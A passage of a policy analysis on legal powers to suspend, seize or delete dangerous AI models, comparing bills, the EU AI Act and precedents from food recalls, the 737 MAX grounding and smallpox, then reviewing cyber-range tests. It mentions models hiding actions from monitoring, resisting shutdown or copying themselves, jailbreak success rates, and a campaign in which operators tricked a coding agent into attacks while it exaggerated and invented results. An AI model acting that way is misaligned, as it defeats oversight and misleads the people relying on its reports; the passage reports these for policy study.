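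An order would take effect immediately and stay in force during judicial review, but the developer could ask a court for a temporary injunction. A judge could then restore the service within days if the state's evidence looked weak. To make such orders workable, developers would have to prepare shutdown procedures with their cloud providers. Al Bayan reports that these would cover halting training, disabling autonomous agents and restricting access. Independent testers would regularly check that a model could not resist shutdown or copy parts of itself to other servers. According to the report, models already running on independent servers are hard to disable, and a complete shutdown would be a last resort.

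Developers would have to report critical incidents within 48 hours instead of 15 days, and imminent catastrophic risks within 24 hours. Faster reporting matters as much to the shutdown power as the legal test, because officials can hardly act on an imminent threat if they learn about it two weeks later.

California's proposal is about stopping models. Neither the governor's summary nor the press accounts mention the state taking custody of weights or having them deleted.

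The legislature could take up the recommendations from December 7. Wiblin's *California has a solid plan to stop rogue AI*, which urges people to support the plan, gives two reasons to expect a law: Democrats hold more than two-thirds of both houses, and the incoming governor, Xavier Becerra, has promised to follow through. Wiblin sees a court challenge as a bigger danger to the plan than Congress, and calls the plan much stronger than anything a government has proposed before. That may be true of the whole package, but EU law already includes a power to get models off the market, while California's plan is not yet law.

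### The EU AI Act

The EU's power works in two steps, and the European Commission has been able to enforce it since August 2026. In the first step, the Commission's AI Office can evaluate a general-purpose model under Article 92 of the AI Act if the company has not supplied enough information to show that it is obeying the Act. The office can also evaluate a model to investigate "systemic risks", for example after an alert from the Act's panel of independent scientists. The Commission can ask for access to the model, including its source code.

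Article 93 then lets the Commission ask a company to meet its ordinary duties under the Act. The Commission can also ask the company to reduce a systemic risk, if the evaluation has given rise to "serious and substantiated concern". And it can ask the company to restrict the model's availability, withdraw it or recall it.

The requirement of serious concern applies only to the second measure. Article 93 lets the Commission take the third measure, which is the most severe, "where necessary and appropriate", and does not state that it needs a weighty reason. But EU law requires public measures to be proportionate, so a court would surely expect such a reason for removing a widely used model.

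Under the EU AI Act, the Commission can ask a developer to withdraw a model before it has hurt anyone. The Act defines systemic risk as a risk specific to the "high-impact capabilities" of general-purpose models, with actual or reasonably foreseeable effects on matters such as public health, safety and fundamental rights. It presumes that a model has such capabilities if its training took more than 10^25 calculations. If the AI Office found through tests that a model could guide amateurs through making a pathogen, and the developer would not fix the problem, the Commission could ask for the model's withdrawal.

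The Commission's procedure is slower than either American emergency power. Before it requests a measure, the Commission may open a "structured dialogue" with the company. If the company offers commitments, the Commission can make them binding instead of requesting the measure. The company normally gets at least ten working days to respond, unless the matter is too urgent. If the Commission had followed the ordinary timetable with Fable 5, this response period alone would have taken up most of the 19 days that the US order kept the model offline.

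A company that ignores a request from the Commission risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with a turnover of €20 billion, the maximum would be €600 million. The company can challenge the request in the EU's courts, but the request stays in force during the challenge unless the judges suspend it.

The Act defines withdrawal and recall for AI systems (the finished products) but not for the models inside them. Withdrawing a system means preventing further supply, while recalling one means getting it back to the provider, taking it out of service or disabling it. For a hosted model, either would presumably mean switching off access for customers in the EU. The developer could keep the weights outside the EU and continue serving the rest of the world.

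### Broader powers that presidents already have

An American president who wanted to stop a model without waiting for Congress would look first at two older laws, neither of which sets a threshold for how dangerous a technology must be.

The Defense Production Act of 1950 lets the president make companies accept and prioritise contracts that national defence requires, and allocate materials, services and facilities. Congress has to renew most of these powers periodically. To use them, the government has to show that it needs something, not that the thing is dangerous. The act is therefore better suited to making an AI company work for the government than to stopping it from offering a model to the public. A president could perhaps direct computing power away from a model by allocating it to defence work, but using the act simply to turn a model off would require a very broad reading of it.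 The original act also let the president requisition property, but Congress let that power lapse in 1953. The act has been more useful for getting information. President Biden relied on it in 2023 to make developers report on their most powerful models, in an order that President Trump later rescinded.

Under the International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA), the president must first declare a national emergency over an "unusual and extraordinary threat" that comes wholly or substantially from outside the United States. The president may then block transactions and freeze property in which a foreign country or national has an interest. A president might use this power to stop American cloud companies from dealing with a Chinese developer, but it would be much harder to use against a model that an American company runs for American customers.

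Even when a model is foreign, IEEPA exempts "information or informational materials". Federal judges relied on this exception in 2020 to block the first Trump administration's restrictions on TikTok. Nobody knows whether a court would treat a file of weights the same way. Publicly available weights may be especially hard to control. Thorlin (2026) argues in *The Supreme Court's Open-Weight AI Regulation Gauntlet* that a series of Supreme Court rulings has left the federal government only a narrow path to regulating open-weight models.

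The Trump administration's policy for frontier models is voluntary. Trump cancelled the signing of an executive order on them, saying it might be too burdensome, as the blogger thezvi recounts in *Trump Signs Executive Order For AI Testing Prior To Frontier Model Releases*. He signed it with one change on June 2, 2026. The order gave the Treasury and the National Security Agency 60 days to set up a classified process for deciding when a model is capable enough to be a "covered frontier model". A developer may then offer such a model for review, and the government gets 30 days with it before the developer shares it with anyone else. Blaze Media's *Is China so scary that we must hand over AI* (2026), an opinion piece, objects that the benchmarks and the threshold are secret.

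The order therefore sets a capability threshold but gives the government no power to shut down models that reach it. Developers of those models can decline the review without breaking any rule. Around this time, Trahan complained that no federal agency had clear authority to intervene when something went wrong. Even so, the Commerce Department intervened ten days after Trump signed the order.

Heath (2026), in *AI 'Regulation' in the Chokepoint State*, criticised the executive order for relying on broad executive discretion and seeking to bypass ordinary rule-making and accountability. The Fable 5 shutdown, which came four days after he published, was a much better example of what he criticised than the order itself.

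### Incidents, capabilities and deletion

| Instrument | Status in early December 2026 | What officials must show | What they may order | Does the order hold during review? | What happens to the weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Kill Switch Act | In House committee | A covered incident has occurred | Limits on access, suspension or shutdown | Yes during reconsideration; silent on court stays | The company must preserve them |
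| Frontier Act | Before the House | Imminent catastrophic risk | Suspension or restriction of development | Not clear | No known provision |
| California proposal | Recommendation | Compelling evidence of imminent catastrophe or serious risk of loss of control | The least restrictive measure that works, up to shutdown | Yes, unless a court grants an injunction | No known provision |
| EU AI Act, Articles 92 and 93 | In force | That the measure is necessary and appropriate | Restriction, withdrawal or recall | Yes, unless a court suspends it | They stay with the developer |
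| Defense Production Act | Long-standing law | A national defence need | Priority contracts and allocation of resources | Usually | They stay with the owner |
| IEEPA | Long-standing law | A declared emergency over a foreign threat | Blocked transactions and frozen property | Usually | Frozen, if a foreign interest brings them within the law |
| June 2026 executive order | In force | A secret capability threshold, for a voluntary review | Nothing | Does not apply | They stay with the developer |
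| SB 1047 | Vetoed in 2024 | Required developers to have a shutdown capability in advance | No emergency order of this kind | Does not apply | They stayed with the developer |

Suppose testers find that a released model could help an amateur make a dangerous pathogen, but its safeguards are working and nobody has misused it. The Kill Switch Act would give officials no power over the model. California could act only if the evidence showed that a catastrophe was imminent, which a laboratory result alone would rarely show. The Commission might have enough grounds to ask for changes, or for withdrawal if the company refused to make them.

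Suppose the model hides some of its actions from its developer's monitoring but harms nobody. The Kill Switch Act would apply immediately, because concealment is a covered incident. California would have to show that the concealment amounted to a serious risk of losing control. If human thieves copied the weights instead, the Kill Switch Act's definitions would not clearly cover the theft, because they mention unauthorised access to weights only when the system itself gains it. The Frontier Act counts such a theft as a critical safety incident, but the duty to report it does not include a power to shut anything down.

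Only the Kill Switch Act strictly requires an incident, and that incident can be harmless. California and the Frontier Act base the trigger on imminent danger. A model's capabilities can be evidence of that danger but are rarely enough by themselves. The EU comes closest to allowing action based on capability, since its definition of systemic risk starts from what a model can do.

Requiring an incident before a shutdown makes it harder for officials to use the power against a company they dislike, because outsiders can check whether something happened much more easily than they can check a forecast. But officials may then have to wait for a first disaster even when they can foresee it. California's proposal tries to avoid this by combining a forward-looking test with a high standard of evidence and quick access to a judge. For suspension, that seems better than requiring an incident, provided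 that the legislature keeps all three parts.

None of these triggers directly requires officials to assess how much risk would remain if users moved to another model. The Frontier Act's exclusion for publicly available information comes closest, but it does not cover rival models. The requirements of proportionality and least restrictive means could lead officials to consider the remaining risk, but they could satisfy the main test in each case without doing so.

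AI laws and bills almost never provide for deleting a model, and the Kill Switch Act favors preserving its weights. Investigators may need to run the model again to find out what went wrong, and the company can use the weights to restore the service if the shutdown order was a mistake.

Two measures are partial exceptions. An early draft of SB 1047 would have let a court order a developer to delete a model, but only if the model had caused harm or posed an imminent threat to public safety. The legislature removed this power before passing the bill. In the EU, the general regulation on product safety checks lists "destroying the product or otherwise rendering it inoperable" among the corrective measures that authorities may require, and the AI Act applies that regulation to AI systems. But the regulation was written with physical goods in mind, and an authority could render a chatbot inoperable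 by cutting off access to it, so the wording is weak support at best for ordering a developer to erase a model's weights.

Seizure has hardly more legal support. The International Emergency Economic Powers Act lets the president confiscate property only when the United States is engaged in armed hostilities or has been attacked by a foreign country or foreign nationals. Even then, he can take it only from foreign owners who had a part in the hostilities or attack. The act would not let him take an American company's weights even if its model was dangerous.

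## What danger justifies seizing or destroying other property?

Governments have hardly ever seized or erased an AI model because it was dangerous, but they have long seized contaminated food, grounded unsafe aircraft and cut down diseased trees. Those cases show how much danger, and how much proof of it, officials and judges have accepted as enough to justify interfering with someone's property.

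### Food and consumer products

Under the U.S. Code's *Title 21*, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) can order a food off the market if there is a "reasonable probability" that it is adulterated or contains an undeclared allergen, and that exposure to it will cause serious illness or death. The statute sets no numerical threshold for a reasonable probability, and the FDA can act before anyone falls ill. The FDA's *Questions and Answers Regarding Mandatory Food Recalls* (2018) lists the evidence officials may use, including inspections, laboratory samples, outbreak data and complaints. They may also consider whether the company has failed to recall the food voluntarily, although this is evidence of the need for state action rather than of the food's danger.

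The FDA must first give the company a chance to act voluntarily. If it doesn't, the agency can stop distribution at once but must offer a hearing within two days. The agency can order a recall only after offering that hearing, and only the commissioner can sign the order. If this procedure had applied to Fable 5, the model would still have gone offline on June 12, but Anthropic could have challenged the evidence by June 14.

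The FDA first forced a recall through this process in April 2018, against Triangle Pharmanaturals, a Las Vegas company that sold powdered kratom, a herbal stimulant. *Tainted kratom prompts first mandatory FDA food product recall*, from CIDRAP, a research centre at the University of Minnesota, reports that six samples had tested positive for Salmonella. The strains did not match those in a national outbreak that had sickened at least 87 people, so the agency had not shown that Triangle's powder had hurt anyone. It acted because any Salmonella can make people ill and because the company ignored its requests.

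A laboratory test in which a model gives dangerous help resembles a positive test for contamination in a powder, but it is weaker evidence of danger. Contaminated powder can harm a customer who swallows it, and doctors know the effects, while a model's answer does harm only if a capable attacker acts on it.

The FDA rarely has to use its power to order food recalls. Its *Annual Report on the Use of Mandatory Recall Authority* records no mandatory food recall activity in fiscal 2024. Even when a company refuses to cooperate, the agency can warn the public, as it did in October 2026 about smoked sprats made without controls against botulism, according to Food Safety News' *FDA issues warning about cold smoked fish because of botulism risk* (2026). Warnings and recalls work for food because people who have the product are themselves at risk and will usually throw it away, whereas someone who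 downloaded a model to hurt others would keep it.

For other consumer products, such as toys and heaters, seizure goes through a judge. The U.S. Code's *Title 15* lets the Consumer Product Safety Commission sue the maker, the seller or the product itself when the product presents an "imminent and unreasonable risk of death, serious illness, or severe personal injury". The court can order a recall, a repair or a refund, or it can condemn the goods, declaring them forfeit. The Commission doesn't have to compare costs and benefits before it sues, though it would be hard to argue that a product's risk is unreasonable without some idea of its benefits.

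A suit against the product has to take place in a district where the product is. That works for a warehouse full of heaters, but for a model with copies in several states and abroad, suing the company would be far more practical.

The Toxic Substances Control Act lets the Environmental Protection Agency ask a court to seize an imminently hazardous chemical (OpenJurist's text of the act). Under the act, a risk is imminent if the injury is likely to happen before the agency could finish an ordinary rule to prevent it. A danger a year away can therefore be imminent if the rule would take two years. Legislators could borrow this definition to make "imminent" less vague in AI law, since a model can go from release to wide use in days and rule-making takes far longer. The disadvantage is that the more slowly a regulator makes rules, the more dangers it could treat as emergencies.

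Officials can sometimes destroy goods before any hearing. In *North American Cold Storage Co. v. Chicago* (1908), the Supreme Court upheld a city ordinance that let inspectors seize and destroy rotten food, because the owner could sue for damages afterwards. But rotten poultry is worthless, so the owner would lose something of value only if the inspectors were mistaken, and then only a few barrels of meat. Mistakenly deleting a model could cost its developer hundreds of millions of dollars. Unlike food, a model's weights don't spoil, so officials could lock them up until a judge had heard both sides.

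### Grounding the Boeing 737 MAX

The grounding of the 737 MAX is the closest precedent for suspending an AI model, because it took every unit of a widely used product out of service while investigators were still working out what was wrong.

A Lion Air 737 MAX crashed off Indonesia in October 2018, killing all 189 people on board. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) then assessed the risk from MCAS, software that could push the plane's nose down. It found that the fleet could have more than 15 fatal crashes over its life of about 45 years if nobody changed MCAS, according to Good Morning America. The FAA let the planes keep flying, with new instructions for pilots, while Boeing worked on a fix. The House Transportation Committee's report on the 737 MAX crashes discusses the FAA's analysis under the heading "Gambling with the Public's Safety".

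An Ethiopian Airlines 737 MAX crashed on March 10, 2019, killing 157 people. The next day the FAA (2019) told other countries' regulators that it would act if the data indicated a need. WHYY's *U.S., Canada ground Boeing 737 Max 8s after Ethiopia crash* reports that about 40 countries had barred the plane by March 13. Canada joined them that day, citing satellite tracking that showed possible but unproven similarities to an earlier crash, and the FAA grounded the plane within hours.

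Some FAA engineers had wanted to act sooner. One made a preliminary estimate that the chance of another crash was more than 13 times what FAA guidelines allowed, according to The Independent's report on a later review by the Transportation Department's inspector general. An official said the analysis suggested a 25% chance of an accident within 60 days. The engineer lacked the detailed flight data needed to complete the analysis, and managers did not review it.

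The managers had a reason to hesitate, because officials were also receiving information about the Ethiopian plane's configuration that, according to the inspector general, "indicated that the accident might not be related to MCAS" (quoted in AVweb). HSToday reports that the inspector general found that the agency broadly followed its usual process for assessing risk after an accident.

If the engineer's rough figure of a 25% chance of a crash over 60 days was right, and the risk was spread evenly, the chance over three days was about 1.4%. With some 150 people on a typical flight, waiting three days meant about two expected deaths. That might have been tolerable if officials had good reason to think better data would arrive by Wednesday, but waiting two months would have been much harder to defend.

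The main difference between the regulators was that dozens of countries grounded the plane until someone could show that it was safe, while the FAA let it fly until someone could show that it was unsafe. The FAA eventually grounded it without claiming to know the cause of the crashes. Its order, *Operators of Boeing Company Model 737-8 and Boeing Company Model 737-9 Airplanes* (2019), cites "some similarities" between the crashes and the possibility of a shared cause. The law required only that the head of the agency find an air safety emergency that called for immediate action.

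So governments have grounded an entire fleet on a suspicion backed by physical evidence and two crashes. Both planes that crashed were 737-8s, but the order also covered the 737-9 because its design is nearly identical. The same reasoning is stronger for AI, since every copy of a model has identical weights.

But the FAA could estimate a crash rate because it had counts of both flights and crashes. *Certified Safe* puts US commercial traffic at over ten million flights a year. Nobody has a comparable record for catastrophes caused by AI models, so a figure like 25% in 60 days is much harder to produce and check. A plane crash also happens at a known place within minutes of the fault. If a model helped someone design a pathogen, the first victims might fall ill months later in another country, and investigators might never connect the outbreak with the model.

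The grounding order was better drafted than the order against Fable 5 because it let planes already in the air finish their flights and let the FAA permit flights without passengers for testing and repairs. The Commerce Department's letter made no such allowance for Anthropic's foreign staff. The FAA lifted the grounding order in November 2020, after 20 months. Its *737 MAX Rescission of Grounding Order* made the planes' return depend on corrections to each plane, maintenance and new pilot training. A suspended model could return on similar terms.

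### When the state must pay

The takings clause of the US Constitution requires the government to pay just compensation when it takes private property for public use. But owners have lost valuable property to public safety orders and received almost nothing.

Cedar rust is a fungus that does little harm to red cedars but ruins the leaves and fruit of apple trees. A Virginia law let the state entomologist order owners to cut down cedars that might spread the fungus to nearby orchards. Experts thought the only practical remedy was to remove every susceptible cedar within two miles of an orchard. The owners in *Miller v. Schoene* (1928) were ordered to cut down many ornamental cedars. They could keep the timber, and a state court allowed them $100 for cutting the trees down, but they got nothing for the value of the standing trees.

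The Supreme Court upheld the order unanimously, reasoning that Virginia had to choose between cedars and apples because doing nothing would have sacrificed the orchards. A state may destroy one kind of property to save another that its legislature considers more valuable to the public. No human life was at risk, so the danger required was modest, but it was well understood how the cedars harmed the orchards, and cutting them down stopped the harm.

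*United States v. Caltex* (1952) arose from a much greater emergency. As Japanese forces approached Manila in December 1941, the US Army blew up the oil companies' terminals to keep them out of enemy hands. The government later paid for the fuel and vehicles the army used or destroyed, but not for the terminals. The Supreme Court ruled 7–2 that the government owed nothing more. The army had not wanted the terminals for itself, and the Court relied on an old rule that officials may pull down a few houses to stop a fire from burning a city. In dissent, Justice Douglas argued that when the government sacrifices one person's property for the common good, the public should pay for it.

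Neither owner won, because in each case the government destroyed property to prevent a greater loss and acquired nothing for its own use. The rule changes when the state keeps what it takes. A farm programme required raisin growers to hand over part of their crop, 47% in one year, so that the government could control supply and prices. The government fined the Horne family for refusing. In *Horne v. Department of Agriculture* (2015), the Supreme Court held that physically taking personal property requires compensation, just as taking land does. The Court reasoned that owners should expect that new regulations may make their goods worthless, but not that the government will take them away.

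For an AI company, these cases point to different results for each kind of order:

- **Suspension** restricts how the company uses its property. Courts usually weigh the loss and the public purpose, and a short halt to prevent serious harm would rarely require payment.
- **Seizure** of weights so that the government could run the model itself would look much more like *Horne*. Officials might owe money even if they only made a copy, because the Supreme Court held in *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984) that trade secrets can be property under the takings clause, and secrecy is a large part of what makes closed weights valuable.
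- **Destruction** to stop an imminent catastrophe could go uncompensated under *Miller* and *Caltex*. If the danger were speculative, or if officials could have locked the weights away instead, the company would have a much better claim.

These are predictions, since no court has ruled on the seizure or destruction of a frontier model's weights. The comparison with Manila also applies only before the weights are stolen, because deleting them afterward would not remove the thief's copy.

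The rules on compensation give officials a bad incentive to destroy a dangerous model, because that could cost the Treasury less than taking custody of it and using it. Legislators can correct this by paying owners even when the Constitution does not require it. The US Department of Agriculture pays farmers for birds it orders killed to contain avian flu, partly so that farmers will report sick flocks promptly. An AI company that expected some compensation would likewise have less reason to hide a dangerous finding.

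Owners can lose property under a destruction order that is later ruled unlawful, as happened with the federal ban on bump stocks, devices that let a semi-automatic rifle fire much faster. After a gunman used them in a massacre in Las Vegas, officials reinterpreted an existing law and gave owners until March 2019 to destroy the devices or hand them in. A federal appeals court denied owners compensation in 2021, and the Supreme Court struck down the ban in 2024, after many had complied. Those owners could buy replacements, but a company that had deleted its only copy of a model's weights would have to train the model again.

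A developer could also argue that its model is protected speech. *Governing AI R&D* (Mark and Scher, 2025) concludes that the First Amendment probably protects a model's algorithms but not its weights. If that is right, a company resisting seizure would do better to rely on its rights to property and a fair procedure.

### The last stocks of smallpox

Smallpox killed about 300 million people in the twentieth century. The World Health Organization (WHO) declared it eradicated in 1980, and laboratories around the world destroyed their samples or handed them over until only two official stocks remained, now in Atlanta and in the Siberian town of Koltsovo. In 1996 the WHO's member states set June 30, 1999, as the date for destroying both. They have postponed the destruction repeatedly, and both stocks still existed in 2024.

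People who want to destroy the smallpox virus, including the late D. A. Henderson, who led the eradication campaign, have stressed the danger that it could escape. Janet Parker, the last person known to have died of smallpox, worked above a laboratory that was studying the virus at the University of Birmingham in England in 1978. Supporters of destruction also argue that scientists have already sequenced the genome and completed most of the essential research, and that destroying the official stocks would make it clear that anyone who kept the virus was a criminal.

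Those who want to keep the smallpox virus reply that researchers need live samples to test drugs, vaccines and diagnostic tools in case the disease comes back. It could come back from an undeclared stock. In 2014, workers found forgotten vials of smallpox in a storage room at the National Institutes of Health, and some of the virus was still viable.

Advances in making viruses from scratch have complicated the argument over whether to destroy the remaining stocks of smallpox. In 2018 a Canadian team published its reconstruction of horsepox, a relative of smallpox, from pieces of DNA ordered by mail. If a competent laboratory can rebuild smallpox too, destroying the stocks removes less of the danger than it once would have. But keeping them also matters less, because scientists who needed the virus later could make it again.

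Much of the case for keeping the smallpox stocks also applies to the weights of a dangerous model. Defenders could study the weights to prepare for similar models, hidden copies could survive an official deletion, and another developer could train an equivalent. Governments have chosen to guard the smallpox stocks instead of destroying them, even though smallpox has done far more harm than any AI model. That is a strong reason to consider secure custody before deletion.

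The smallpox precedent is not conclusive. Delay was always the easier decision because the virus could still be destroyed later, whereas destroying it would have ruled out further research on it. Repeated delay can preserve something dangerous indefinitely without anyone showing that it should be kept. Keeping the virus locked away also disrupted few people, because nobody outside a few laboratories used it. Locking away a popular AI model would preserve its weights but disrupt its users almost as much as deleting it. And smallpox was held in two known buildings, which made it much easier to guard than a file that people have already downloaded.

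### Models the Federal Trade Commission had deleted

US authorities have already made companies delete AI models, though for reasons that had little to do with catastrophe. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) polices unfair and deceptive business practices. Three of its settlements required deletion:

| Company | What the FTC alleged | What the company had to delete |
|---|---|---|
| Everalbum (2021) | Its photo app misled users about face recognition and kept photos after users deactivated their accounts | The photos and face data concerned, and the models it had developed with users' photos |
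| WW, formerly Weight Watchers (2022) | Its weight-loss app collected data from children as young as eight without proper parental consent | The data, and algorithms derived from it |
| Rite Aid (2023) | Its face recognition system wrongly flagged shoppers as thieves | The images, and models derived from them |

Lawyers call this remedy algorithmic disgorgement. A company that made a model from data it had no right to use should not keep the benefit, just as a thief should not keep the interest on stolen money. Because this reasoning doesn't depend on what the model can do, it applies even to harmless models and gives no grounds for destroying a very dangerous one built on lawful data.

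Rite Aid's case comes closest to a danger standard. The FTC alleged that the system led staff to follow, search and accuse innocent customers, including an 11-year-old girl, and that it produced more false matches in mainly Black and Asian neighbourhoods. A practice is legally unfair if it causes or is likely to cause substantial injury that consumers cannot reasonably avoid and that is not outweighed by benefits to consumers or competition. Unlike the food recall standard, this test explicitly weighs the product's benefits. But Rite Aid's harm was already happening, in the company's own shops, to people investigators could identify.

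The three orders show that deletion can work as a legal remedy when one company controls the files. The orders also covered work derived from the original data, and Rite Aid had to tell outside firms to delete what they held. But each company settled, so no court had to decide whether the FTC could impose deletion on a company that contested it. The models were also small, specialised systems with few outside users. If a frontier developer had trained its main model on unlawful data, an order to delete it would affect millions of people who had nothing to do with the violation, and a judge would have good reason to consider whether a fine or compensation for the people wronged would be enough.

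## How much do today's models help people cause mass harm?

Officials who recall food or ground an aircraft can rely on laboratory samples and crash records. The nearest equivalent for an AI model is a test in which researchers ask it to do something dangerous, usually with its safeguards switched off. The test measures how much the model could help someone who had stolen its weights or got past every filter. Ordinary customers get less help because the public version refuses many requests. People on both sides of the argument tend to treat evidence about what a model can do without safeguards, what it does for ordinary customers, or what harm attackers have actually done with AI as if it settled the other two questions.

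The evidence is much better for cyberattacks than for biological and chemical weapons.

### Attacks on simulated networks

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, builds "cyber ranges", which are simulated computer networks for a model to attack. One, The Last Ones, imitates a company's network. A complete attack takes 32 steps, from exploring the network to taking full control of it, and AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours. The model starts with access to the network, so it does not have to break in.

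*Measuring AI Agents' Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios*, the paper on this range, compares seven models released between August 2024 and February 2026. Each tenfold increase in the computing power a model could use on an attempt added about the same amount of progress, and the researchers saw no plateau. A model's score on the range therefore depends partly on how much computing power the tester is willing to pay for.

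In April 2026, with a budget of 100 million tokens per attempt, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 completed an average of 16 steps. Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had held back from general release, averaged 22 and was the first to finish the whole attack, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that a later version of Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 finished it too. The later Mythos also finished Cooling Tower, a shorter simulated attack on an industrial control system. That result matters more for mass harm than the attack's length suggests, because such systems run power stations and water plants.

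These two networks have no security staff and little defensive software, and a model faces no penalty for setting off alarms. In a real company, an intruder that set off many alarms might be removed within an hour. AISI therefore concluded only that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended networks once someone had given it access.

AISI then spent five months building a harder range, Zero Energy, and predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve it, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*. Zero Energy imitates a company that does sensitive research. The company has separate networks for the office, the administrators and the researchers, and runs automated security software on its machines. Unlike in The Last Ones, AISI did not plant a route to the goal, so a model had to find its own.

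AISI announced on December 1 that two OpenAI models had cracked its hardened cyber range. GPT-6.2 Astra typically needed 15.4 hours and $168 of computing, while the older GPT-6 Astra needed 42.6 hours and $429, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026).

| Simulated network | Model | Complete attacks |
|---|---|---|
| The Last Ones (undefended) | Claude Opus 4.6 | None |
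| The Last Ones | Mythos Preview, April version | 3 of 10 |
| The Last Ones | Mythos Preview, later version | 6 of 10 |
| The Last Ones | GPT-5.5 | 3 of 10 |
| Cooling Tower (undefended, industrial) | Mythos Preview, later version | 3 of 10 |
| Zero Energy (hardened) | GPT-5.6 Sol | None |
| Zero Energy | GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 |
| Zero Energy | GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 |

The results in the last two rows are less decisive than they look. Mathur reports in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* that a setup error let both models reach internal systems they should first have had to break into, although they had no login details. AISI had also turned off an important Windows protection that did not work well in the simulation. The network was small and used no cloud services, which is unusual today, and no person or AI was responding to alerts.

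Peter Haigh of the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the UK government's cyber defence agency, said that the results did not prove that AI "can reliably compromise any hardened organization today" or show that a model could evade a capable security team (Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities* quotes both remarks). But he also thought it possible, and perhaps likely, that the newest models could break into some British companies' networks on their own, because many are less secure than the simulated one.

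Tests on real products had similar results. Irregular, a security company that worked with OpenAI on the evaluation, gave models 226 challenges involving current software and hardware, again without planted flaws. GPT-6 Astra solved 86 and GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI's previous flagship, solved 34, according to Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*. Astra found previously unknown flaws in a widely used database and in an up-to-date mobile device. Neither model solved any challenge in the hardest category.

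Irregular measured how well the models avoided detection in a separate set of small tasks. Astra scored 52% and its predecessor 51%, although Astra was clearly better at nearly everything else. Avoiding detection is also the skill AISI's ranges test least. The newer models may therefore have improved less against a company with an alert security team than their results on the ranges suggest.

### OpenAI's "Critical" rating

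On September 1, 2026, OpenAI announced that GPT-6 Astra had reached the "Critical" level for cybersecurity in the Preparedness Framework, its system for rating dangerous capabilities. The company had never given a model this rating before. A model qualifies if, without human help, it can either find previously unknown flaws of every severity "in many hardened real-world critical systems" and write working exploits for them, or devise and carry out a new kind of attack on hardened targets given only a general goal.

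OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known flaws into working exploits. OpenAI was concerned that Astra might have seen some of the answers in training, so it built a second test from 20 serious flaws that had become public more recently. Astra did far better than GPT-5.6 Sol on those too, and it found and used two unreported flaws during this test. With experts directing it, Astra then produced working attacks on a hardened browser and a hardened operating system.

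OpenAI seems to have applied the "Critical" label early. One browser and one operating system are hardly "many" systems, and no attack on a fully hardened target succeeded in Irregular's tests. It is better for a safety label to come too early than too late, but this one does not establish that Astra could break into any given power company or hospital.

Two days after the announcement, OpenAI began releasing Astra. It had trained the model to refuse harmful requests more reliably, added classifiers, and set stricter limits for accounts it considered risky. Automated monitors check the model's reasoning and actions and can stop a task. At first, only a small group of testers got the advanced cyber abilities, and OpenAI planned to extend them to more defenders. The version on general sale reviews code for security problems but refuses to write a proof-of-concept exploit, according to The Indian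 Express's *OpenAI's new Astra model can code better*. Subscribers therefore get a much weaker version than the one that solved Zero Energy, though both run on the same weights.

How much weaker depends on how well the safeguards hold. On OpenAI's own set of cyber jailbreaks, Astra refused 91.5% of requests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. If each attempt had an independent 8.5% chance of success, someone who tried ten times would have about a 59% chance of getting at least one answer. The real chance could be far lower, because a jailbreak that fails once will often fail again, and the classifiers and account checks add further obstacles. An attack would also take much more than one answer. Still, a patient attacker may get through even when the model refuses more than 90% of requests.

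Safeguards also don't always improve from one model to the next. GPT-6.2 Astra, which also has a Critical rating, went on sale in November. In early tests it was easier to jailbreak than GPT-6 Astra, so OpenAI made it refuse more requests, according to Infobae's *OpenAI lanzó GPT-6.2 y limitó su ayuda en ciberseguridad* (2026). OpenAI admits the new model is less useful than its predecessor for permitted security work.

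AISI's testing in 2025 suggests that safeguards delay misuse. The institute found some way past the safeguards of every system it tested, but the time its testers took to find a universal jailbreak rose from minutes to several hours between generations of models, according to the Department for Science, Innovation & Technology's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*. The extra hours would deter a casual criminal, but an intelligence service could easily put in that much work.

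### What a company's threshold is for

OpenAI could rate Astra Critical and sell it the same week because the rating determines how much protection the company must put around the model. OpenAI wrote in August that it created the framework as a guide for spotting progress in capability and then "planning what our company would do". A Critical rating requires stronger safeguards during development and before release, and OpenAI held back some of Astra's training while it built them. The rating did not make Astra illegal, and OpenAI has never proposed that a company should lose its model for reaching Critical.

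Companies usually test models against these thresholds without the safeguards that apply to customers. That makes sense for deciding how strong the safeguards need to be, but the resulting rating is a poor basis for confiscation because it leaves out how well they work. The rating better reflects the danger if someone steals the weights, because the classifiers and account checks run as separate systems and would not be stolen with them.

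Seizing models based on company ratings would also discourage candour, as the Fable 5 order may have done. A company could avoid seizure by defining "Critical" more narrowly or by stopping its tests just short of that rating. A government that wants a threshold for seizing models should write its own and have someone other than the company test models against it.

### What attackers have done so far

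In September 2025 Anthropic detected a spying campaign, which it labelled GTG-1002 and attributed with high confidence to a group backed by the Chinese state. The operators used Anthropic's coding agent to target about 30 organisations in technology, finance, chemicals and government. They deceived the agent into treating the work as defensive testing. It did an estimated 80 to 90% of the tactical work, and people stepped in at a few decision points. *Sovereign by necessity?* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026), a paper on access to frontier AI, calls the campaign a qualitative change in how attackers use these models.

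A few of the intrusions succeeded. The model exaggerated its findings and sometimes invented results, so the operators had to check its work by hand. Outside analysts noted that most of the tools were ordinary open-source ones, and that the organisation and volume were new. The campaign shows that a determined group got past a public product's safeguards and saved a lot of labour. It is weaker evidence that AI let the group do something it otherwise couldn't, since a state's hackers can already break into companies. Anthropic was also reporting on the misuse of its own product, and outsiders have had little chance to check its figure of 80 to 90%.

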